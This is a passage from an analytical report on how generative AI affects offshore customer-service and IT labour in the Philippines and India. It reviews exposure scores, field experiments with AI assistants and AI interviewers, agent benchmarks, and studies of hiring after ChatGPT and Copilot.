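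If occupations count as exposed when they score above the median, the exposed share would not change even if AI became better at every occupation by the same amount. The order of the scores would stay the same, and half of all occupations would still lie above the median. Pizzinelli and colleagues warn that their scores compare occupations and cannot give the absolute number of exposed workers, but many people quote the resulting percentages as absolute measures.

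Complementarity can wear away too. Pizzinelli and colleagues allow for this with a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − w × (θ − 0.31))

When w = 1, the formula is unchanged. A lower w represents a society that has come to trust AI with more responsibility. At w = 0.5, the call-centre agent in the example scores 6.05 and the lawyer 5.40, half the gap at w = 1. No one has measured w, but broadband companies that let an AI agent approve refunds are already lowering it for one kind of decision.

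### Whether American job descriptions fit offshore jobs

Attaching O\*NET scores to Filipino or Indian workers assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. Research on poorer countries challenges this assumption but differs on whether it understates or overstates exposure. Cucio and Hennig cite evidence that some occupations there contain more routine work, which would make their own estimates too low. *Workers' exposure to AI across development stages* (2025), from the Polish research institute IBS, instead finds that exposure in low-income countries is about 0.8 US standard deviations below that in high-income countries after accounting for the tasks people actually do. It attributes most of the difference to computer use and education. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, also stress that tasks and digital access differ between rich and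 poor countries.

Exposure estimates corrected for conditions across a whole country could mislead when applied to offshore services. A clerk in a provincial office may keep paper records and have a slow internet connection, but an agent in a Manila contact centre works on a computer all day, often in the client's own software. The lower national estimate therefore probably does not apply to the agent.

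Offshore jobs may also have less complementarity than the same jobs in the United States, because meeting people face to face raises θ. Suppose the lawyer in the example works in Manila and only reviews contracts for a firm in Chicago. If her communication rating is 20 instead of 80, θ falls from 0.65 to 0.55. The median is 0.58, so she moves from the complementary group to the at-risk group, although her job title and law degree are the same. Companies offshore the parts of an occupation that people can do remotely, which an American average for the whole occupation doesn't reflect.

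### From exposure to actual use

An exposure score does not account for the price of AI, the wages it would save, or how much more work clients would buy if prices fell, so it cannot be used to predict whether a client will automate or whether demand will make up for the lost work. A 2017 ILO study, cited by Cucio and Hennig, put 89% of the Philippine BPO workforce at high risk of automation. The industry kept growing, and its revenue rose by 9% in 2023.

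The scores seem to have some predictive value. In the World Bank's job-posting data, advertisements fell by about 20% for the most exposed white-collar occupations with the least complementarity, but not for exposed occupations with high complementarity.

Exposure to AI does not always match its use. The ILO examined conversations with Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, from six Southeast Asian countries in February 2026. Computer and mathematical tasks had the largest share, while office and administrative tasks had a small one despite their high exposure. Singapore's labour ministry found a similar gap when it surveyed 2,560 employers between January and March 2026. In information and communications, 74.1% of firms had adopted AI, compared with 21.1% in administrative and support services, which include call centres.

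The World Bank reports that ChatGPT use per person is well below rich-country levels in India. Offshore companies are ahead of the rest of the economy in using AI. By March 2025, 12% of job advertisements for business services in South Asia, most of them in India, asked for AI skills, compared with 4% for other jobs.

National usage figures can also miss the automation that matters most to offshore workers. Claude.ai conversations do not include the AI agents that companies build into their own customer service systems. And if a broadband company in Ohio automates its complaint handling, workers in Manila lose work to AI used in the United States. Pizzinelli and colleagues likewise note that, through trade, workers can lose their jobs to AI located abroad even when few companies at home have adopted it.

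Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed 40 exporters of digital services, 20 workers, and 15 officials and other stakeholders in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. The Philippine companies employed more than 30,000 people in contact centres and business processes and more than 7,000 in IT services and software. Most interviewees saw AI as a helper and few as a competitor. The companies said that displacement was still modest, but it appeared to affect mainly junior and lower-skilled workers, the same groups that stand out in the adjusted scores.

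The study suggests that IT companies have more to gain than contact centres, because they can build and sell AI products. Contact centres rarely have the engineers to do this, and the products could compete with their existing services. These views deserve some caution, because companies that sell human labour have reason to play down the threat to it. IBPAP, the Philippine industry association, and IT Park Uzbekistan, a technology park that companies register with, also helped arrange the data collection. In addition, a supplier might not know that a client was testing its own AI agent.

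## Experiments and tests on customer support, recruitment and coding

Exposure scores depend on judgements about what AI could do, whereas experiments measure what happens when workers receive an AI tool or when AI does the task itself. Most of these experiments took place in rich countries, but three large studies included offshore workers or people applying for offshore jobs.

### Support agents with an AI assistant

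Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for an American company that sells business software (*Generative AI at Work*, 2023; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025). Some agents worked for the software company and others for outsourcing firms. About 80% of all the agents were in the Philippines.

The assistant used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant's developer trained the model further on past customer chats, giving extra weight to chats handled by the best agents. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore each suggestion, and on average they followed 38% of them.

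The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people were available to train the agents, and the budget covered a limited number of users, so members of the same team started at different times. This allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to make a difference-in-differences comparison between the change in each agent's output after getting access and the change among agents who did not yet have it. Managers chose who went first, so the result is less certain than that of a randomised trial. The effects on speed were almost identical when the researchers used the date each team first got access instead of the date each agent did.

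With the assistant, agents resolved 0.30 more issues an hour, 15% above the earlier average of 1.97. Chats had averaged 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of issues resolved hardly changed. The 15% figure is based on only some of the agents, because the outsourcing firms did not record resolutions consistently.

With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more issues an hour. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese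 company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

The assistant also made the agents' English read more like a native speaker's, and this effect was larger in the Philippines than in the United States. Customers asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. Both results support the argument that AI could make offshore workers more attractive to clients. Some of the improvement lasted when the software failed, as agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before it was introduced.

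Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could answer the same number of questions with 12% fewer hours of work. The number of agents it needs also depends on demand, however, and the study had no data on wages or on the company's demand for labour.

If demand does not grow, the lost jobs could be hard to see because so many contact-centre workers leave every year. Suppose a centre employs 1,000 agents and 600 leave in a year, a rate within industry estimates. If it needs 12% fewer agents, it can shrink to 880 without layoffs by hiring 480 replacements instead of 600, a 20% fall in hiring. The assistant may reduce hiring further by making people stay longer. Among agents with less than six months' experience, it was associated with a 40% fall in departures, although the company may have given access to people it expected to stay.

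### Job interviews by an AI voice agent

AI can also conduct the interviews for these jobs. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the outsourcing company Teleperformance. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, which paid about $280 to $435 a month.

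The firm randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was not human. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

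Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay in it for at least a month. Most of the recruiters surveyed had expected AI interviews to be lower in quality.

The additional offers do not seem to have gone to weaker candidates, although recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher than their own and could have been more lenient towards its applicants. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were about 6% more likely to start work and to stay a month. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

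When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI interviewer. One likely reason is that it could interview them immediately. However, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems.

The AI did not speed up hiring overall. Among successful applicants interviewed remotely, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it. A company that automates one step may therefore save less time than it expects if people still have to do the next one.

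The AI was also not certain to save money at Philippine wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that an interview by a human costs $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03. At the highest AI price, a recruiter in Manila is cheaper than the AI, but a recruiter in a high-wage country is more expensive across the whole range. These figures are adjusted estimates rather than the firm's accounts, but they are consistent with the earlier argument that low wages can delay replacement.

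The experiment is relevant to other telephone work because the AI held an entire conversation with a stranger, while the support assistant only made suggestions. Its success may not extend to harder calls. Jabarian and Henkel cite another experiment in which AI was less effective than people at collecting debts by phone. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, notes that the evidence comes from one recruitment provider and mostly entry-level service jobs, and does not justify letting AI choose whom to hire. After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

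The recruiters did outsourced work too, so the experiment also tested automating part of their own jobs. In a survey afterwards, 68% expected AI to have a major effect on them personally, and only 12% expected the effect to be positive.

### Coding assistants

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best randomised evidence on coding that includes an outsourcing company. It combines trials at Microsoft, an unnamed electronics manufacturer and Accenture, a consulting and outsourcing company whose participating developers worked in Southeast Asia. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of developers earlier access to GitHub Copilot. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly completed code as developers typed.

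The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually reviews before they are added. The table gives the estimated effect of using Copilot on the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

| Trial | Developers | Change in pull requests | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, mainly United States | 1,746 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
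| Accenture, Southeast Asia | 320 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined estimate | 4,867 | +26.1% | 10.3 |

The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from roughly 6% to 46% for the combined result. For Accenture it runs from about −19% to 55%, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether Copilot increased output there. The estimates apply only to developers who adopted the tool, and 30% to 40% of those offered it never tried it.

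Some of the Accenture results suggest that Copilot lowered code quality. Developers with Copilot compiled their code 92% more often, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. They may have been accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether the code worked. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues found no sign of lower quality, and reviewers approved a larger share of the proposed changes.

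At Accenture, the researchers also compared developers who had adopted Copilot with those who had not, without using the random assignment. Adopters had 53% more pull requests, almost three times the randomised estimate. An IT services company's own productivity figures could overstate the effect in the same way if they cover only willing adopters.

Accenture had begun another trial but abandoned it after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. Cui and colleagues had to guess who had used Copilot in that trial, and the resulting estimate of 39% fewer pull requests is too imprecise to be of much use. Including the trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%. Two of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

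Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. Novice support agents also gained more from their AI assistant. This could make freshers more valuable to an employer, but it could also let a company do the same work with fewer of them.

### AI working alone

The GPT-3 tool made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and Copilot could not complete a change request on its own. The 15% and 26% gains are therefore not upper limits on the labour that AI agents could save in 2026.

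Agents may not help beginners the way assistants do. An assistant passes on what experienced workers know, but an agent could take over the simple cases that beginners learn from. J.C. Punongbayan, an economist at the University of the Philippines, argues in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that firms will need paid apprenticeships if automation removes these tasks.

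Researchers test customer-service agents in simulated companies. In *τ-bench*, published in 2024 by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight booking or return a purchase. The agent has the company's rules and access to its database, and it passes a task only if it leaves the database in the correct state. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed fewer than half the tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on the telecommunications part of a later version, τ²-bench.

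The original test also measured how often an agent succeeds every time it repeats the same task. If an agent succeeds on 95% of attempts and its errors are independent, it will succeed eight times in a row only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). In the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded eight times in a row less than 25% of the time. Consistency matters in a contact centre, where the same request arrives thousands of times. Simulated customers are also easier to serve than many real ones, who may leave out important facts or try to commit fraud. The 76% average resolution rate reported for the commercial agent Fin is closer to what a client could expect, but each company's rate depends on the questions it receives.

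*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 longer projects, mostly past jobs supplied by freelancers, in fields including product design, architecture, video production, game development and data analysis. A typical project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

The AI receives the client's written brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare the result with what the freelancer delivered. A project counts as completed if at least two of them judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The automation rate is the percentage of projects the AI completes.

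In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI work they examined and missing parts in 36%, such as videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while the other models in its comparison scored about 21% or less.

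That is a sixteenfold increase in 13 months, but the share of projects can differ from the share of money or hours they represent. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025 but would have earned 1.2% of the available money ($1,720 of $143,991), because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

The index is also an imperfect guide to offshore services. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires contact with the client or a team, but contact centre work consists almost entirely of contact with customers. They also excluded back-end development, the programming of the servers and databases behind an application, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their platform. Indian IT companies do a great deal of back-end development.

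| | Freelance project in the index | Managed offshore process |
|---|---|---|
| Work | A different task each time | Similar cases, repeated thousands of times |
| Instructions | One brief with all the files | Written procedures and the client's own systems |
| Contact with people | None | Customers, colleagues and the client |
| Measure of success | One product a client would accept | Agreed speed and accuracy over months or years |
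| Likely result of an error | One rejected product | The same mistake in many customer accounts |

Repetitive offshore processes are easier to automate because a company can write down the rules, test the AI on old cases and correct its errors. Automation is harder when the work involves customer contact or access to live systems. An AI that handled a million cases a month and got 98% of them right would still make 20,000 mistakes a month. The 2.5% score in 2025 was therefore poor evidence that contact centres were safe from automation, and the 41.3% score does not mean that AI could take over two-fifths of their work.

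### Clients that replaced support staff

Several companies have already used AI to reduce their support staff. Rogelberg reports that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer service roles. "I need less heads," he said. This reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000, though Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of people to other departments. Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the cuts.

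Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a much smaller cut. In July 2025, it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot that the bank said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union replied that calls were increasing and that team leaders had to answer phones. In August, the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted it had been wrong to consider the roles redundant.

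Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a more relevant case for offshore workers because outsourcing companies employed most of its support agents. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers now resolved their problems in less than 2 minutes instead of 11.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again. It kept its AI assistant, which still largely ran the service alongside the new recruits, although many reports treated the hiring as a failure of AI. In November 2025, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. A client like Klarna that needs fewer outsourced agents can buy fewer hours from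 its suppliers without announcing any layoffs of its own.

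## Studies of hiring since the release of ChatGPT

A company that needs fewer people can hire fewer replacements instead of laying off staff, so the effects of AI may appear first in hiring. Two large studies find weaker demand for junior staff, but neither separately examines the companies that sell offshore services. The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) analyses online job adverts, most of them Indian. Raymond and Dillon follow multinationals that bought GitHub Copilot, many of which employ engineers in India.

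### Job adverts in South Asia

The World Bank used 28 million adverts from August 2020 to early 2025, which the labour market research company Lightcast had gathered from job sites. Its economists counted the adverts for each occupation in each month. They then tested whether the more exposed occupations fell behind after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In simplified form, their model is:

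log(adverts) = β × after × exposure + occupation effect + month effect

"After" is 0 up to November 2022 and 1 in later months. The occupation effect accounts for permanent differences, such as developers having more adverts than proofreaders. The month effect removes changes that affect every occupation in the same proportion, such as a general boom in hiring. β is the remaining change per point on the exposure index, on which occupations range from about 5 to 7.

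The estimates of β are in log points, so a value of −0.329 means that the number of adverts was e^(−0.329) = 0.72 times what it would otherwise have been, a fall of 28%. The World Bank estimated β separately for four groups of occupations, from the least to the most complementary with AI.

| Complementarity of the occupations | β (log points) | Standard error | Change in adverts per point of exposure |
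|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −0.329 | 0.090 | −28% |
| Second quarter | −0.390 | 0.109 | −32% |
| Third quarter | −0.222 | 0.085 | −20% |
| Highest quarter | −0.144 | 0.115 | −13% |

These estimates only weakly support the World Bank's conclusion that adverts fell by about 20% for the most exposed jobs with low complementarity but not for those with high complementarity. The largest fall is in the second-lowest quarter by complementarity rather than the lowest, and the difference between the lowest and highest quarters is only about 1.3 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent.

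In another version of the model, which pools all the occupations, the effect of one extra point of exposure is −0.994 + 1.269 × θ, where θ is the complementarity score. This means a fall of 34% for the invented call-centre agent (θ = 0.45) and 16% for the invented lawyer (θ = 0.65) in the discussion of exposure scores. The effect reaches zero only at θ = 0.78, the highest score that Pizzinelli and colleagues found for any occupation. Complementarity therefore seems to reduce the fall without preventing it, though the coefficient on θ is significant only at the 10% level.

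### Slower growth in adverts

All of these falls are relative. Adverts for the most exposed occupations without complementarity still grew by 41% on average, while adverts for the least exposed occupations grew by 96%. At those rates, the most exposed group would have 28% fewer adverts than if it had grown as fast as the least exposed group.

The World Bank also reports that demand for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to machine operators. Because this fall is relative, the number of call-centre adverts may still have risen. The World Bank appears to have calculated the figure from the two occupations' exposure scores instead of counting their adverts, so 24% is probably the fall its statistical model predicts for any job as exposed as a call-centre agent's.

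Machine operators are also a weak comparison group in these data. Together with other plant workers and assemblers, they account for 0.7% of the adverts but 7.4% of workers in the region's labour-force surveys. Professionals account for 51% of the adverts and 6% of workers. Adverts for the least exposed occupations roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and some of that growth may have come from employers of manual workers moving their recruitment online. The month effect cannot remove such a shift, because the shift would raise adverts for manual jobs more than for office jobs. The World Bank acknowledges that changes in Lightcast's coverage could alter the sample's biases over time.

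### Business services and rising exports

The World Bank studied the kind of work that foreign companies send to South Asia by grouping 37 occupations as business services, including software developers, accountants, data entry clerks and contact-centre clerks. It reports that after ChatGPT's release, these jobs grew 35% more slowly than other jobs, and their wages fell 8% relative to the rest. The 35% is −0.349 log points read as a percentage, and the exact conversion is 29%. The wage figure is based only on the 16% of adverts that state a salary.

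AI exposure explains only part of the gap in job adverts. When the World Bank added the exposure score to the model, the fall for business services shrank from 0.349 to 0.261 log points, so about three-quarters of the gap remains between jobs with equal exposure scores. AI may account for some of the remainder if the score understates how much of this work AI can do, but the remainder could also have a cause unrelated to AI, such as foreign clients cutting their budgets.

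The World Bank defines business services by occupation rather than industry, so the category includes accountants in Indian hospitals and developers in Indian banks, as well as the staff of outsourcing companies and GCCs. The fall in adverts therefore does not measure hiring by offshore suppliers.

India's technology services exports kept growing quickly while hiring slowed. The World Bank interprets this as early evidence that technology companies are becoming more productive. That is plausible, but job adverts measure recruitment, not the number of people employed. If fewer employees resign, for instance, a company needs fewer adverts to keep the same number of staff. The World Bank adds that the region could lose business if foreign clients automate the work themselves.

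The share of job adverts asking for AI skills rose over the same period, from 2.9% in January 2023 to 6.5% in March 2025, and these jobs paid roughly 30% more than others in the same occupation and city. But they were still a small part of the market, and companies may fill them with experienced staff instead of the people they no longer recruit for routine work.

Some of this change in Indian hiring began before ChatGPT. A study of Indian job adverts from 2010 to 2019 by Copestake and colleagues, cited by the World Bank, found that growing demand for AI skills in the service sector reduced the number of other adverts and the wages offered. The effect was strongest in skilled jobs that involved analysis and communication.

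### Using contract reviews to isolate the effect of Copilot

The World Bank's study infers the use of AI from an occupation's exposure score. Raymond and Dillon instead use data on which companies bought an AI tool and when. Their sample covers 5,414 multinationals with 45 million employees from January 2021 to June 2025. All of them already used GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and reviewing code. GitHub began selling the AI tool, Copilot, to large companies in January 2023, and 62% of the sample had bought it by mid-2025. Data on hiring and departures came from Revelio Labs, which compiles online professional profiles, mainly from LinkedIn. Dillon works for Microsoft's research division.

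Simply comparing buyers with other companies would be misleading, because the buyers were larger and had hired more heavily in the technology boom of 2021, so their hiring had further to fall. After November 2022, technical hiring at the buyers fell 10% relative to the other companies, but their technical headcount rose 7% on the same basis. Depending on the measure, this comparison could be used as evidence that AI reduces employment or that it increases it.

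Raymond and Dillon avoid this problem by using the dates of contract reviews. GitHub's customers review their contracts with its sales staff about once a year. These reviews are a convenient time to buy Copilot because they already bring together the lawyers, security staff and purchasing department who usually have to approve new software at a large company. The review dates were fixed before Copilot went on sale, so a company with a review in February 2023 was likely to buy it sooner than one with a review in November, for reasons that had little to do with its hiring plans.

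The main estimate combines two effects, both measured four quarters after the review and relative to companies that had not yet had theirs.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of the review on the share of companies with Copilot | +21.5 percentage points |
| Effect of the review on quarterly technical hiring | −0.073 log points (7% fewer hires) |
| Effect on hiring divided by effect on adoption | −0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340 log points (29% fewer hires) |

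The result of this division is called a Wald ratio. Suppose 1,000 companies have a review. A year later, about 215 of them have Copilot that would not otherwise have had it yet. The other 785 either would have bought it anyway or still do not have it, so the review should not have changed their hiring. If hiring fell by an average of 0.073 log points across all 1,000 companies, the 215 must account for the whole change, or an average of 0.340 log points each. A company that hires 55 technical workers a quarter would then hire 39.

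The ratio is valid only if the review affects hiring through Copilot alone. It would be wrong if companies also reset their recruitment budgets at the time of the review. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable effect on hiring from reviews in the year before Copilot's launch, although they could follow companies for only two quarters afterwards. Hiring of accountants did not fall after the later reviews, which makes a general hiring freeze less likely. Companies with early reviews were larger, but allowing for different trends by size and industry barely changed the results.

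### How precise the Copilot estimates are

The 95% confidence interval for the 29% fall runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The evidence is stronger for the smaller effect of the review itself. In the monthly data, technical hiring was 7.6% lower a year after the review, a result significant at the 5% level. Technical job adverts also fell by about 14%, while the time they stayed open did not change detectably. Hiring therefore seems to have fallen because companies wanted fewer people, not because they struggled to find them.

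Raymond and Dillon found no significant rise in separations, which include resignations and layoffs, but this result is also imprecise. For companies that bought Copilot because of the review, the interval runs from 28% fewer separations to 89% more.

They also found no detectable change in technical headcount. The average company in the sample employs 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month. A 7.6% cut in hiring means about 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical workforce. Hiring can therefore weaken for a year before the change shows in a company's headcount, especially if departures also vary from month to month.

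### Fewer junior coders

Among companies that bought Copilot because of the review, quarterly hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. The interval for this estimate runs from a fall of 72% to a rise of 1%, so it just includes zero. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change for experienced software engineers.

A comparison between different kinds of technical job provides better evidence. Raymond and Dillon used a language model to estimate from job descriptions how much of each job consisted of coding. The share ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products. Software, application, data and quality-assurance engineers had the four highest shares. A year after the review, junior hiring in these four roles had fallen by 16% relative to junior hiring in the other four (−0.180 log points, standard error 0.053). There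 was no such difference among experienced staff.

AI explains the fall in junior hiring better than a general downturn does, because the fall was in code-intensive jobs and Copilot writes code. Companies often cut junior hiring in downturns too, but a general downturn would probably also have reduced it in less code-intensive jobs, such as network infrastructure and cybersecurity, where the estimates show no fall.

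Companies continued to recruit experienced software engineers in similar numbers but became more selective. New recruits had held their first degree for about 1.3 years longer than earlier recruits, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher.

In the experiments, novices gained the most from AI assistants, yet these companies hired fewer of them. This may be because experienced engineers used Copilot for work they would previously have given to a junior colleague. Juniors also tend to receive separate, clearly specified coding tasks, whereas a senior engineer's coding is mixed with system design and responsibility for the result. Some managers may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, and they could reverse those cuts if it did less than they expected.

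During the study period, Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions about it. The data end before August 2025, when Anthropic launched the enterprise version of Claude Code, its coding agent. Agents that can finish a day's work on their own could reduce hiring further and affect experienced engineers too.

### Hiring in India and work bought from suppliers

In 2021 and 2022, about 58% of the companies in the sample had at least one technical employee in India. Raymond and Dillon tested whether technical hiring there changed differently from hiring in each company's home country.

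| Technical hiring four quarters after the review | Estimate (log points) | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | −0.060 | 0.189 | −35% to +36% |
| Home country | −0.029 | 0.054 | −13% to +8% |

The estimated fall in hiring is larger in India, but the range is wide enough to include a fall or a rise of a third. The figures also measure the effect of having a review, not of buying Copilot. Estimating the effect of buying Copilot with the Wald method would mean dividing them by roughly 0.2, which would make the ranges about five times as wide in log points. The figures provide no evidence that Copilot moved work to India, but they do not rule it out.

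Raymond and Dillon included only companies headquartered in the Americas and Europe, which leaves out Indian suppliers such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys. The data also cover only people these companies employ directly, so most of the Indian staff in the sample probably work in GCCs. If an American insurer renews its contract with an Indian supplier for 70 engineers instead of 100, the loss of 30 positions does not appear in the insurer's hiring data. If the insurer moves those positions to its own GCC, the data show a rise in Indian hiring.

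### Interest rates, overhiring and other causes

Technical hiring at the companies in Raymond and Dillon's sample fell 29%, from an average of 55.3 people per quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. The estimated effect on companies that bought Copilot because of a review is the same size. This does not mean that Copilot caused the whole fall, because many companies had not bought it. Raymond and Dillon estimate Copilot's share of the fall under three assumptions.

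| Assumption | Hires lost per company per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| All companies are affected only as much as the average company was by its review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot reduced hiring only at companies that bought it because of the review | about 3 | 19% |
| Copilot reduced hiring by the same proportion at every company that bought it | 8.1 | 51% |

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how companies that would have bought Copilot anyway responded to it. They may have used it to expand and so reduced hiring less than other companies, or they may have reduced it more. Raymond and Dillon therefore treat the three figures as illustrations and do not regard 51% as a firm upper limit.

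Other causes were clearly important. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release and ten months before GitHub began selling Copilot to large companies. The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates that same month. Higher rates make new software projects more expensive to finance, so clients may postpone them. At companies that never bought Copilot during the study, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

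Companies had also hired unusually fast after the first year of the pandemic. During 2021, technical hiring rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of the technical workforce per month. Some of the later fall was probably a return to normal, particularly at the companies that went on to buy Copilot, because their hiring had risen the most. Raymond and Dillon also list changes in the tax treatment of software development as a possible cause. AI may account for some of the rest, for example if companies used AI tools other than Copilot.

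Trade policy is a less likely explanation for these results. The United States announced broad new tariffs in April 2025, after the periods covered by the World Bank's data on job adverts and the 2022–2024 comparison. The tariffs could have affected later hiring if they made American clients more cautious about spending on technology.

Interest rates and overhiring are a bigger problem for the World Bank's study than for the Copilot study, because they affected some occupations more than others. If higher rates reduced adverts for software developers by 20% and adverts for machine operators by 5%, developers' adverts would fall by 16% relative to machine operators' (0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84). The estimated effect of ChatGPT would wrongly include this fall. Raymond and Dillon warn of the same error in studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI.

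According to the World Bank, adverts for exposed jobs fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, whereas in the Copilot study the estimated fall in hiring began about five months after the review. Few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks, so the immediate part of the fall is more likely to reflect the technology slump already under way, or employers' expectations of what AI would do.

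### Entry-level jobs in the United States and India

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, points to the same weakness among young workers in American records from the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment fell by around 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, according to a summary in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025). Employment of older workers in the same occupations grew. The declines occurred where AI automated tasks rather than assisted workers, and wages changed little.

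Chen and colleagues found a more favourable result in a monthly US household survey. After ChatGPT's release, average earnings in the more exposed occupations rose by $89 a week (in 2010 prices) relative to similar but less exposed occupations, while unemployment hardly changed. They suggest that AI made workers more productive and so raised demand for them.

These results do not necessarily conflict with a fall in entry-level hiring. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. Average earnings can also rise because companies hire fewer beginners. If a team has eight engineers earning $2,000 a week and two juniors earning $1,000, average pay is $1,800. If the juniors leave and the company does not replace them, the average rises to $2,000 without anyone getting a raise. The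 survey also changed how it records very high earnings in April 2024, which could account for part of the rise in earnings in well-paid occupations.

In the World Bank's data on South Asian job adverts, each extra point of AI exposure went with a 25% relative fall in adverts for jobs that required up to five years of experience after ChatGPT's release. There was no significant change for jobs that required more experience.

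Adverts for jobs that required only secondary school fell by 28% per point of exposure, while adverts for jobs that required a college degree did not fall significantly. Indian IT companies mostly recruit engineering graduates as freshers, so freshers belong both to the low-experience group, where adverts clearly fell, and to the graduate group, where there was no clear fall. The World Bank does not report separate results for graduates with little experience. Indian IT companies also recruit many freshers on college campuses, and online job adverts may miss much of that hiring.

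## What Indian IT companies report about staff, prices and revenue

The hiring studies leave out India's large IT suppliers, but these companies publish their staff numbers and results every quarter. The five largest are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. Their combined headcount fell by about 7,000 in FY26, then rose by 16,055 in the first half of FY27 (April to September 2026).

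| Company | Staff, 31 March 2026 | Net change, FY26 | Net change, July–September 2026 | Freshers hired, April–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 584,519 | −23,460 | +4,258 | 24,000 |
| Infosys | 328,594 | +5,016 | +4,480 | 8,000 |
| Wipro | 242,156 | +8,810 | large fall | 1,000 |
| HCLTech | 227,181 | +3,761 | rise | – |
| Tech Mahindra | 147,623 | −1,108 | +1,928 | – |
| All five | 1,530,073 | −6,981 | – | – |

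The figures up to March come from the companies' quarterly results. Most of the later ones come from Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The number of freshers at TCS comes from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), whose headline misprints the net addition, which was 4,258.

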